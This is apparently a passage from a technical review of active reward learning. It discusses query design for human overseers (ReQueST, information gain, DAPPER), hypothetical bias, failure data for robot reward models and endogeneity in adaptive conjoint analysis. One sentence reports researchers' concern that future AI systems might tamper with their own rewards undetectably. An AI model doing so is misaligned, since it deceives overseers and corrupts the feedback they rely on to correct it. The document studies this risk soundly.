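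Better generators do not stop a learner from producing cases that are hard to recognise, because the learner searches for them. Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Active Learning for Label-Efficient Pan-Organ Ultrasound Diagnosis*, built EvoDiff, which steers an image generator towards scans that a classifier finds hard to diagnose. Benign and malignant breast lumps look clearly different under weak steering, but under strong steering the signs of disease blur, although the organ is still recognisable. Duan and colleagues stress that the blurring is deliberate and does not mean that the images are of lower quality.

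EvoDiff uses each of these images to search for the real scans that most resemble it, and radiologists see and label only those scans. In tests on existing datasets, the resulting classifiers were the most accurate in 43 of 48 comparisons with other ways of choosing scans. Duan and colleagues estimate that the method would cut radiologists' work by 24% to 84% compared with labelling random scans. They assume, however, that a scan chosen by EvoDiff takes no longer to label than a random one, which is doubtful when the system looks for difficult cases.

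An overseer may be unable to find the answer even when the scan comes from a real patient. Six radiologists who labelled scans from the collection were right about 70% of the time overall, but less than 40% of the time on ovaries. More experienced radiologists did no better on ovaries than less experienced ones.

The problem is likely to grow as a learner improves. At first the learner is uncertain about many cases that people find easy, so asking about its uncertain cases works well. Later it can predict the easy answers, and more of its remaining uncertain cases will be ones that people also disagree about. A language model asked to write a film review that a good classifier can't label as positive or negative might produce "It is exactly the film its director set out to make." A penalty for unrealistic content, like the one in ReQueST, would let that sentence through, and an overseer still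 couldn't tell whether it was praise.

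## Questions about situations that could not happen

An overseer may recognise everything in a query even though it shows something impossible. Suppose a system learning to drive presents a video in which a car is in the left lane in one frame and on the far pavement in the next. The pictures are clear, but no car moves that fast, so the query is infeasible. A child running out between parked cars is feasible but rare. A blurred image halfway between a 5 and a 7 is unrecognisable, because the overseer can't tell what it shows.

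Whether a situation can happen depends on the environment. In a simulator whose roads are always dry, a car never slides straight ahead when the driver turns the wheel, but on ice this is common. If the learner knows only the simulator, a rule against asking about impossible situations would stop it from asking about skids, which matter a great deal in winter.

### How ReQueST constructs a query

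*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), a method that generates hypothetical behaviour for a person to judge.

The learner first acts at random in its environment and records what happens. It uses the recordings to train a generative model with two parts. One part covers the situations in which an episode can begin, and the other, the dynamics model, predicts what follows each action. Together they score how probable any trajectory τ is, up to a constant factor:

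p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the successive states and a₀, a₁ and so on are the actions. A single absurd jump makes one of the factors almost zero, and therefore the whole product too.

The learner then searches for the trajectory with the highest value of

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J, the acquisition function, scores usefulness and λ sets how much realism counts. Because of the logarithm, making a trajectory ten times less probable always costs 2.3λ. If λ is 0.1, the learner will accept that loss of realism for any gain in J above 0.23. If λ is 0, realism counts for nothing.

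The overseer labels each step of the resulting trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, and a group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward, which in one experiment was 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe, so a step with a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe had a predicted reward of −0.1. The learner keeps asking until the overseer is satisfied with the reward model. It then plans its actions, using the dynamics model to predict their results and the reward model to score them.

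Ideally, J would measure how much the overseer's answer would improve the finished system's performance. Calculating that is impractical, so Reddy and colleagues use four simpler scores and construct a separate query for each. The last column of the table describes the resulting queries in Car Racing, a simple video game.

| What the learner looks for | Purpose | Result in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
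| Steps on which its networks disagree | To get answers that will change the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | To find bad behaviour that the reward model rates as good | The car follows the road and takes a bend |
| Low predicted reward | To collect examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
| Difference from earlier queries | To cover a wide range of behaviour | The car stands still, because it was moving in most of the earlier data |

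The most helpful kind of query varied between tests. In Car Racing, removing the queries with low predicted reward hurt performance most, because unsafe states were otherwise scarce in the data. In the other two tests, the queries on which the networks disagreed mattered more.

Reddy and colleagues illustrate the method with the trolley problem. A train is heading towards some people, and its driver can let it run on or divert it to another track. A consequentialist wants to harm as few people as possible, while a deontologist, in this example, refuses to divert the train towards anyone. Both would divert the train if the other track is empty, and both would let it run on if the other track has more people than the current one. Answers about these common cases can't show which view the overseer holds. The two views conflict only when the other track has some people but fewer than the current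 one, so the learner should ask about that case, which is rare but could happen.

### How realistic the queries should be

Reddy and colleagues tried different values of λ in three tests. In all of them, programs that could look up the correct answer replaced the human overseer.

In the first experiment, the learner had to classify handwritten digits. Its training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the final test contained only 0 to 4. The generative model had seen all ten, so ReQueST could draw the missing digits and ask the human about them. Allowing some unrealistic images improved the results, but an intermediate λ worked best.

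In the second test, the learner had to steer a point across a square to a goal while avoiding a trap in the upper right. The point started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, near the trap, in the final test. Reddy and colleagues compared only λ = 0 and a setting they labelled λ = ∞, in which the learner chose only the actions and the dynamics model worked out the rest, so every query was feasible according to that model. They designed the test so that only λ = 0 would succeed, and only λ = 0 did. Its reward model identified 100% of the unsafe states, and the point never entered the trap. Two other learners could ask only about behaviour they had carried out in training. They never found out about the trap and failed in 75% of their final runs.

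This result does not show that a learner needs to ask about impossible events. Each query showed a single step from the starting corner. A real step could cover at most a hundredth of the square's side, so a feasible query could not get near the trap, while with λ = 0 a query could show the point jumping straight into it. A feasible trajectory of about 150 steps could also have reached the trap. The advantage also depended on the change of starting point. When Reddy and colleagues tested the reward models in the training environment instead, ReQueST did no better than the other learners and sometimes did worse.

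In Car Racing, where training and testing used the same starting conditions, feasible queries (λ = ∞) worked best. With the realism penalty alone, even a high λ produced incomprehensible videos, so Reddy and colleagues had to start each query from a real frame and limit what followed to combinations of outcomes that the dynamics model could predict. The videos were probably incomprehensible because a learned model scored realism, and a search for high-scoring trajectories tends to find that model's mistakes.

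The main weakness of these experiments is that the simulated overseers could not be confused. In the digits test, the overseer was a classifier that would name a digit for any image, however blurred. In the navigation test, the overseer checked only where the point ended up, so an impossible jump made no difference. A person might judge the jump by where it ended, refuse to call it good because it was impossible, or assume that the video had skipped. Reddy and colleagues suggest that realistic queries suit Car Racing partly because people would struggle to interpret unrealistic ones. That is plausible, but testing it would require human overseers.

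### ReQueST with human overseers

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried the method with people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022). Their learner had to collect three apples in a 3D video-game world, on a platform it could fall off. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring this world while trying not to fall off, and their recordings trained the dynamics model. Another 10 hours of human work trained the reward model. For each of 700 short invented clips, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the learner was doing at each moment.

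Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The ReQueST agent was less capable, collecting two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three.

Training the dynamics model did not require recordings of falls. When Rahtz and colleagues removed them all, retrained the models and collected new curves, the final system was about as safe as before. The contractors had given low scores for getting close to the edge, which was apparently enough to keep the learner away from it. Some dangers come with less warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instant.

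Unlike the programs in the earlier study, the contractors could be confused. Apples flickered in and out of view, and longer clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to draw a score of 0 if a clip was too blurry to follow. But 0 was also the score for a clip with no apple in sight, so the reward model could not distinguish an unclear clip from one in which nothing important happened. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding any pair of clips that a rater marked "can't tell".

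Recording uncertainty as a neutral score could be dangerous. A dynamics model will probably produce its worst images of situations it has rarely seen, and the contractors had orders to avoid unsafe situations. Clips that show danger might therefore be more likely than others to get a 0 for being unclear.

The method assumes that people can recognise an unsafe state, or at least one close to it. Rahtz and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for current tasks but may not hold for future systems, which might tamper with their own rewards in ways that humans can't detect. Their study also doesn't show how people respond to impossible events, because every clip began with a real frame and the learner chose only the actions that followed.

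### Imagined choices and real ones

Even if an overseer understands a hypothetical question perfectly, their answer may not match what they would want if the situation were real. Economists call this hypothetical bias, and they usually measure it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay in a real sale.

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) combined 83 such comparisons from 28 studies. The median hypothetical price was 1.35 times the real one, and the mean was 2.60 times, raised by a few extreme results, including one of 25 times. The bias also grew with the amount. According to the paper's statistical model, people who say they would pay $10 would really pay about that much, while people who say $32.50 would pay only half that. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt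 and Bijmolt, 2020) found a smaller average overstatement, of 21%, across 77 studies.

Two reviews disagree on whether the bias shrinks when people choose between options, which is how a learner that relies on comparisons would question them. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people made choices than when they named a price. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that inferring prices from choices between products added about 10 percentage points to the overstatement. Part of the disagreement may come from how the reviews classify a yes-or-no question about a single price. Murphy and colleagues count it as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct question about price.

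Some experiments find almost no bias. Aoki and Akai (2022), in *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment*, estimated in a laboratory test that shoppers buying mandarin oranges valued each gram of carbon reduction at 0.53 yen when the purchases were real and 0.52 yen when they were hypothetical. But Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, argues that recent studies reporting no significant difference have not measured the kinds of hypothetical bias that matter.

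The bias can reverse when the outcome is unpleasant. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, people bid more money to avoid eating foods they disliked when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. All participants made the hypothetical bids first, so the order may have affected the result. The result still fits the others if people give too little weight to unpleasant consequences they will not face, whether spending money or eating something nasty. An overseer might likewise judge an imaginary crash too leniently.

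A uniform bias would do little harm to a reward model. If hypothetical questions made every difference in value 1.35 times as large, a 73% chance of choosing the better option would rise to 79% under the Bradley-Terry model, but the options would stay in the same order. The order can change if people overstate benefits and understate dangers. For example, if an overseer would really regard the time saved by a fast route and the risk of frightening a pedestrian as equally important, their answers to hypothetical questions could still teach a delivery robot that the fast route is better.

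Replacing invented clips with real ones might not solve this. In the economists' experiments, a choice is real if the person making it has to pay the money or eat the food. A contractor who rates a video of a real robot in a distant laboratory has no more at stake than one who rates an invented video, so both may be too lenient. Changing how the question is asked may work better. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analysed 131 studies and found that several techniques reduce the bias, including warning people about it, asking how certain they are, and persuading them that their answers will have consequences. Overseers should be easy to persuade, since their answers will train a system that acts on them.

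### The case for asking about failures

A learner that asks only about realistic behaviour may never ask about rare dangers. ReQueST's penalty doesn't distinguish a rare event from an impossible one, because p(τ) measures how well a trajectory fits the recordings. A trajectory may have a low probability because it breaks the laws of physics, because it seldom happens, or because nobody has recorded it. Raising λ discourages questions about all three kinds of trajectory.

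Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models for robots are already trained on too few examples of failure. Recording failures takes time and can damage equipment, and dataset builders often filter them out. Tian and colleagues tested three reward models on human-scored videos of real robots. The models agreed with people on which of two attempts was better 72% to 77% of the time when the robot was picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time when it was using tools. Guessing would score 50%. In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it was supposed to avoid, yet all three models gave it high rewards.

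Tian and colleagues then gave one of the models examples of failure before it scored new videos. Written descriptions hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of a failure improved it by about 10% on the hardest tasks. In response to the objection that a reward model could instead learn to report when it is uncertain, they argue that designers cannot measure how often a model trained only on successes mistakes a failure for a success.

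They also want more artificial failures, but only to supplement real ones. ReWind, one of the three models they tested, had learned from successful recordings altered to look like failures. One way to alter a recording is to reverse it, but a reversed video of someone pouring nuts onto a plate shows the nuts leaping back into the cup. The label is right, because the task is being undone, but the event is impossible and doesn't show what a spill looks like. When Tian and colleagues showed ReWind a robot spilling nuts beside the plate, its predicted rewards kept rising. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey from November, reports that such models still learn mostly from successes and artificial failures.

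More realistic artificial failures can help. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared four sources of failures: people guiding a robot arm by hand, the robot's own attempts, videos of people doing the task badly, and simulation. Failures from each source were used to improve a reward model, which was then used to train a robot on three tasks. The robot succeeded 40% of the time with the original reward model and between 60% and 73% with the improved ones. Failures from guiding the arm gave the best average, but the cheaper sources came close.

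Thiruvenkadam and colleagues simulated failures by changing one stage of a successful demonstration, for instance by opening the gripper too early or stopping the arm halfway. With five examples per task, crude images without surface textures improved the reward model as much as lifelike ones. With ten, the lifelike images improved it further, while the crude ones made it worse than it had been with no added failures. The two sets came from different simulators, so realism may not explain the whole difference. With 25 or more examples per task, even the lifelike simulations made the reward model worse than the original, although it had also trained for longer.

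Software labelled these simulated failures, so the experiment does not test human judgement. But it suggests that a system could ask about dangers without showing impossible events if it started from a real recording and changed one thing that could have gone wrong. An overseer who understands the original recording will probably understand the altered one. Awasthi and colleagues proposed much the same method for patient records.

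## Comparisons too close for a human to judge

Two options can both be clear and possible, yet too close for the overseer to choose between. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. The robot starts with a possible range of 0 to 10 metres per second. To split this range in half, it might ask whether the overseer prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

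Halving the range worked well in high-low because the overseer never made a mistake. But under the Bradley-Terry model, an overseer comparing two speeds this close in value answers almost at random.

A learner can be unsure how the overseer will answer for two reasons. Its hypotheses about what the overseer wants may conflict, with one strongly favouring option A and another strongly favouring option B. Or all its hypotheses may rate A and B about equally, so that the answer is close to random whichever hypothesis is true. In both cases the learner predicts A with a probability near one half, so an acquisition function that uses only this prediction treats them alike. Conflicts between hypotheses become rarer as the learner improves, but a learner that constructs trajectories can always create another near-tie by pairing a trajectory with a slightly altered copy. Market researchers look for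 near-ties on purpose, under a rule called utility balance.

### Volume removal

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a learner that finds out how people want a car to drive by constructing pairs of trajectories for them to compare. It gives every hypothesis about the overseer a weight. After each answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that answer, so the total weight shrinks. The lost weight is the "volume removed", and the learner asks the question it expects to remove the most. In simulated driving, this learner found the intended reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct them.

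Let p be the probability of answer A, averaged over the hypotheses, and let the weights add up to 1 before the question. Answer A occurs with probability p and removes 1 − p of the weight, while answer B occurs with probability 1 − p and removes p. The expected volume removed is therefore

2p(1 − p)

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is one half.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question comparing two identical trajectories maximizes the volume removed. Under every hypothesis, each answer has a probability of one half, so either answer halves every weight. This removes half the volume, but the weights keep the same proportions, so the learner gains no information. Bıyık and colleagues say volume removal works in practice only because the best question is hard to find. The search tends to settle on another pair that scores better than its close neighbours, and that pair may be informative.

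### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues' alternative is to choose the question with the highest value of

H(q | Q) − E[H(q | ω, Q)]

Q is the question, q is the answer and ω is what the overseer wants. H measures uncertainty in bits, and E is an average over the learner's hypotheses about ω. H(q | Q) is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. E[H(q | ω, Q)] is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew what the overseer wanted, which is the overseer's own uncertainty in choosing. The difference is the information gain, or how much the learner should expect to learn about ω from the answer.

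Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about the overseer's type. If the two items in a pair are identical, the learner and the overseer each have 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If one type of overseer would answer "A" with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, the learner still has 1 bit of uncertainty, because the two probabilities average to one half. But either type of overseer has an uncertainty of −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or about 0.29 bits, so the information gain is about 0.71 bits.

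| Pair of options | Chance of "A" under each hypothesis | Expected volume removed | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Overseer's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Slightly different | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Clearly different, hypotheses disagree | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
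| Clearly different, hypotheses agree | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the first three pairs the same score. Information gain ranks them by how much they reveal. It also rejects the last pair, which is easy to judge, because the learner can already predict the answer.

The same calculation works for the robot and the plate. Suppose a speed's worth falls by one unit for each metre per second it is away from the overseer's ideal. Then 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second differ in worth by at most 0.2, so the overseer picks the better one only 55% of the time and the answer provides about 0.007 bits. Asking about 2 and 8 metres per second also splits the range in half, but anyone whose ideal speed is below 3.5 or above 6.5 would answer correctly at least 95% of the time. That question provides about 0.76 bits, roughly 100 times as much.

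An "About Equal" button only partly repairs volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues model the button by assuming a smallest difference that a person notices, which they set to 1. Identical trajectories then no longer get the highest possible score, but they still score 0.64. That is higher than the 0.59 for a pair whose worths differ by 3, where which trajectory is better depends on which of the two hypotheses is true. In simulations on four robot tasks, the button improved volume removal considerably, but learning was still faster with information gain.

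### Tests with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with 15 participants on two simulated tasks (driving a car and tossing an object into a basket) and with 12 on a real robot arm. Participants first ranked the features of the task, to encourage them to answer consistently. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. After each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

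Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported significantly fewer indistinguishable pairs on the two simulated tasks. At the end of those tasks, they watched the behaviour each method had learned from their answers, and they significantly preferred the result of information gain (p < 0.05). The easier questions therefore also seem to have taught the robot better. But volume removal is a weak baseline, and in simulations information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did.

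Choosing questions by information gain doesn't guarantee that they will be easy, because the learner also needs good options to choose from. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to rate the same statement about ease. The median rating was 4.5 out of 7 for a method that used information gain to pick pairs from a stock of random movements in random surroundings, and 5.0 for one that showed variations on the behaviour the robot currently rated best.

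Tung and colleagues' own method also uses information gain, and it got 6.0. It samples several hypotheses about what the overseer wants, works out the best trajectory under each, and picks the most informative pair. Each option is therefore something that some overseer might want, whereas the random movements did not have to reach the goal. The method can also alter the surroundings, for instance by turning grass into gravel.

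The random movements did well in one of the simulations, where a robot had to deliver food through a network of streets. Like the programs that first answered ReQueST's queries, the simulated overseers could not be confused. When people answered instead, the reward learned from random movements had a median correlation of 0.57 with the intended reward on that task, compared with 0.78 for Tung and colleagues' method. The participants were following instructions, such as to avoid asphalt, so the study shows how easily people can apply a preference they are given, which may be easier than working out their own.

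### Selecting pairs that look different

Other methods try to measure directly whether two options are easy to compare. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects clips in which a robot's gripper moves around rather than staying in one place, then pairs clips in which it moves in different directions. On six simulated tasks, such as opening a door, robots trained with this method succeeded 97% of the time on average, against 70% for the best existing method.

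A scripted teacher, rather than a human, answered these questions by comparing the clips using the simulator's own scores, so it never got a close comparison wrong. The improvement therefore can't have come from sparing the teacher difficult questions. It probably came from more useful clips and from a separate change to how the robot explores. Ni and colleagues found that performance fell sharply when they made 10% of the answers wrong, but they did not test whether people make fewer mistakes on the pairs their method selects. Two movements in different directions can also be equally good, and a gripper may do something very important while staying still, such as letting go of a cup.

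A learner can instead find out from the overseer which pairs are hard to judge. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five people watched a reference video of a four-legged robot and chose which of two other videos was closer to it. All five judged the same 105 pairs and could answer "Can't decide". They gave that answer for about 60% of the pairs with the smallest differences and for none with the largest. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time even on the pairs with the smallest differences, so people can still provide useful information about small differences.

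DAPPER trains a second network to predict which pairs will get a "Can't decide", and favours pairs it predicts people can judge. It also rewards the robot for moving in ways that are easy to tell apart from its earlier behaviour. For training, Kadokawa and colleagues replaced the people with a program that could not decide when the difference was below a threshold they chose using the human results. In another test, GPT-5 compared the videos. It could not decide on 24% of DAPPER's pairs, against 47% for a standard method, and its answers were 85% accurate with DAPPER, against 62% with the standard method.

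Methods that succeed with artificial answers may not succeed with human ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports that, in an additional test with crowd-sourced human answers, none of the methods tested did better when choosing its questions than when asking random ones. The cause may be disagreement among the many people who answered, rather than close comparisons, because the methods assume a single overseer.

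### Why a comparison is hard

Information gain favours easy questions only if the answer model accounts for what people find hard, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. The Bradley-Terry model treats a comparison as hard only when the options are close in worth, so a learner that relies on it can be misled by the answers. Suppose the learner has two equally likely hypotheses and expects the overseer to choose the first option with probability 0.95 under one and 0.05 under the other. If the overseer can't see the difference and guesses, the learner becomes 95% sure of one hypothesis, and half the time it is the wrong one. This is worse than wasting a question on an identical pair, which would have left its beliefs unchanged.

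How much a true near-tie reveals about the overseer's values depends on how the options differ. An "About Equal" answer for two almost identical routes reveals nothing. But if one route is fast and passes through a crowd while the other is slow and avoids it, the same answer shows how much time the overseer would give up to avoid the crowd. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, using the "About Equal" answers led to faster learning than discarding them on three of the four tasks. DAPPER's reward model loses this information because it learns only from pairs in which the overseer chose one option over the other.

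A comparison can also be hard because the overseer lacks information. Someone watching two videos of a robot carrying a mug may be unable to see how full it is. They may guess, or they may choose confidently from what they can see, in which case their answer won't reveal the problem. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) reports that one participant in a robot study found it "tricky" to work out what the questions were about, and suggested that the robot could say which trajectory was better at avoiding a collision. The paper attributes such difficult questions to volume removal, but the participant seems to have needed help seeing a difference that mattered. Notes like those Merker and colleagues' robot adds can direct attention to a feature, but they can't show what the video leaves out.

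Finally, the overseer may understand both options and still be torn between values. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer et al., 2024) discusses a study in which people decided which of two patients should get a kidney. In one pair, both patients would gain 25 years of life. Patient A had three elderly dependents and had waited five years, while patient B had no elderly dependents and had waited one year, but worked 30 hours a week compared with A's 10. Participants judged 60 pairs a day for ten days, with six of them repeated daily. For some of the repeated pairs, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the participant's own usual choice, and answers varied more on pairs that people found difficult.

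Making the options more different resolves a near-tie, but it may not resolve a conflict of values. Suppose an overseer's choice between two patients depends on a weighted sum of their differences. If the weights are fixed, doubling every difference doubles the sum. Under the Bradley-Terry model, increasing the sum from 1 to 2 raises the chance of the better choice from 73% to 88%. But if the overseer gives dependents more weight on some days than on others, doubling the differences also doubles the day-to-day variation in the sum. The overseer is then no more consistent than before, and a learner that treats the new answers as more reliable will rely on them too much.

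In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, a learner that chose its questions by information gain did better than one that asked random questions, even when the overseer's answers to close comparisons were very noisy. When the overseer's weights varied, it did better only if the variation was small. Its advantage also shrank when the overseer used information that the learner did not have.

### When the hard questions matter

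A system that avoids hard questions could also avoid the ones that people most need it to get right. For example, a hospital that uses software to help allocate kidneys will want to know how the software handles cases that divide people, because nobody needs help choosing between two patients when one is the better candidate in every respect.

When a comparison is hard because the options are nearly the same, the learner loses little by skipping it. It makes no practical difference whether a robot reaches for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. But two options can also be close in value because large considerations on each side almost cancel out, as with the two patients. Weighing those considerations slightly wrong may matter little for that pair, but the learner will apply the same weights to other patients, for whom the considerations don't cancel out.

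Information gain tends to postpone hard questions rather than eliminate them, because the remaining hypotheses become more alike. Once the robot knows that the ideal speed is between 4 and 6 metres per second, no choice between two speeds can provide more than about 0.19 bits, and even an overseer whose ideal speed is at the end of that range would answer correctly only 88% of the time. This fits Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, in which information gain reduced wrong answers mostly on early questions.

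However, the learner may stop before it gets to the hard questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain for the time or effort it takes to answer, and the learner stops when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. If every penalty were 0.2 bits, the robot would stop once it had narrowed the range to between 4 and 6. That is sensible for reaching speeds but could be a serious mistake for kidneys, because information gain doesn't measure how much depends on the answer.

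A strong preference for easy questions can also slow learning. When Kadokawa and colleagues made DAPPER favour easily judged pairs more heavily, the simulated overseer could judge more of them, but the learner needed more questions because it kept getting the same kinds of pair. A milder preference worked better.

A learner can sometimes work out a hard answer from easier ones. If an overseer rejects a large risk to save one minute and accepts a tiny risk to save an hour, the acceptable trade-off must lie in between, and further questions can narrow it down from both sides. But this depends on the learner assuming the right kind of rule. Keswani and colleagues describe one person who cares whether a patient is over 50 but not about their exact age, and another who gives dependents more weight when the patient is young. In their simulations, when the overseer followed if-then rules, a learner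 that assumed a simple weighted sum often gained little or nothing from choosing its questions.

Some hard questions may have no stable answer. A person deciding who should get a kidney might choose patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday, and neither choice is necessarily a mistake. A reward model trained on both answers will score the two choices about equally, just as it would if the patients were almost identical, so its output won't show that the overseer was torn.

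## Bias from choosing each question in light of earlier answers

A learner can distort what it learns even when it has no incentive to favor a particular result. Every answer contains some error, and a learner that adapts its questions uses each answer both as evidence of what the overseer wants and to choose the next question. An error in one answer can therefore affect whether later answers correct it. Some of the clearest work on this problem comes from market research, where companies have adapted questionnaires to individual customers for decades.

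### Adaptive conjoint analysis

Conjoint analysis uses buyers' judgments of whole products to estimate how much each feature matters to them. A feature's partworth is the amount it adds to a product's total worth. If a laptop bag's handle has a partworth of 20 and its mesh pocket has one of 15, a bag with both is worth 35 more than a bag with neither.

In adaptive conjoint analysis, software first asks a customer how important each feature is. It then shows pairs of products, and the customer says which is better and by how much. After each answer, the software updates its estimates of the partworths and looks for a new pair whose estimated worths are as close to equal as possible, a rule called utility balance. Supporters of the rule argue that obvious comparisons reveal little and that people think harder about close ones.

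Hauser and Toubia (2005) argue in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that the rule biases the results. The method was popular at the time, making up 37% of its maker Sawtooth Software's sales in 2001, and it still chose questions the way it had in the late 1970s.

### How one error selects the next question

Hauser and Toubia start with a product that has only two features. Let w₁ be the partworth of the handle and w₂ the partworth of the pocket, with w₁ the larger. The first question compares a bag that has only the handle with a bag that has only the pocket. The customer's answer is

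w₁ − w₂ + e

where e is a random error that averages zero. The software then asks about whichever feature now seems less valuable, comparing a bag that has only that feature with a plain bag, because that pair seems closest. It works out the other partworth from the two answers together.

Suppose the true partworths are 20 and 15, the first answer is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low, and the second answer is exact.

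| Error in first answer | First answer | Feature in second question | Estimate for handle | Estimate for pocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 15 | Pocket | 30 | 15 |
| −10 | −5 | Handle | 20 | 25 |
| Average | 5 | | 25 | 20 |

Both answers are right on average, but the estimates of both partworths average 5 too high. When the error in the first answer favours the handle, the software asks about the pocket next and leaves the handle's inflated value uncorrected, and vice versa. If it had always asked about the pocket, the handle's estimate would have been 30 or 10, which averages to the correct 20.

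The proof in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* covers any error that averages zero. The estimates of both partworths are too high by the same expected amount, which is the average of e if every error below w₂ − w₁ counts as zero. That amount is a larger share of the smaller partworth, so the less important feature is overestimated more in proportion. In the example, the pocket's estimate is 33% too high and the handle's is 25% too high. The questions should be independent of the errors in the answers but are not, a problem economists call endogeneity.

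Hauser and Toubia compare the general problem to the winner's curse in auctions. When something is worth the same to every bidder, such as an oil field, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated its value most, and so tends to pay too much. Utility balance picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap, and a gap is more likely to look small if earlier errors have shrunk the estimate. The customer then tends to report a larger gap than the software expected, and on balance the corrections push the partworths up.

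### Simulations and a field comparison

To see how large the bias could be, Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 customers with identical tastes, who each answered 20 questions about a bag with ten features. The true partworths were 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and the errors had a standard deviation of 20. The average estimate was 11.8 for the feature worth 10 (18% too high) and 111.6 for the feature worth 100 (12% too high).

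The percentage error varied between estimates, which distorted the relative importance of the features. The partworth for a $30 price cut, which was 20, came out 18% too high, and a company uses that figure to convert the others into dollars. The most valuable feature, a protective "boot", was worth $150 to customers, but the estimates put it at $142. A company that could add the boot for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

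To test whether the bias came from the questions' dependence on errors in earlier answers, Hauser and Toubia ran further simulations. They kept the questions that the software had chosen but replaced the errors in the answers with new random ones. The questions were as closely balanced as before, yet the average overestimate of about 6.5 points became an underestimate of 0.5, which was not statistically significant. The bias therefore arises because the same errors that helped to choose the questions also go into the estimates, and close comparisons alone do not cause it. In another simulation, the bias grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then levelled off, so asking a few more questions would not have removed it.

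The evidence from real customers is weaker. In an earlier study of laptop bags, 80 people answered adaptive questions and 88 answered a fixed set. The partworths were 42% larger on average with the adaptive questions, and the two sets of results supported different decisions. The adaptive answers implied that the average customer would pay about $28 for a handle, and the fixed answers implied about $16.

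Hauser and Toubia call this comparison only suggestive. The two groups may have had different tastes, both sets of answers contained errors, and people may have stretched their answers to use the whole scale. Small partworths did not grow significantly more in proportion than large ones, though the theory predicts they should, and three of the ten partworths were lower with adaptive questions. The difference between the groups is also much larger than the 11% to 18% in the main simulation, so the winner's curse probably explains only part of it.

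A different bias appears when customers' preferences vary and an analyst fits one set of partworths to everybody's answers. The software tends to ask directly about a feature when the customer seems to care little for it, so those answers underrepresent the people who care most. In a simulation of such customers, the combined estimates were 41% too low. Reward models also usually combine answers from many people. But Hauser and Toubia found no significant bias in simulations of another adaptive method, in which customers chose the best option without saying how much better it was. Their figures therefore can't be applied directly to learners that ask for simple choices.

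### The reply from likelihood

Liu, Otter and Allenby replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007) that analysts can ignore how the software chose its questions, provided they use the full likelihood. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to all the data. Write q for a question, a for an answer and w for what the person wants. Then

P(data | w) = P(a₁ | q₁, w) × S(q₂ | q₁, a₁) × P(a₂ | q₂, w) × S(q₃ | q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂) × …

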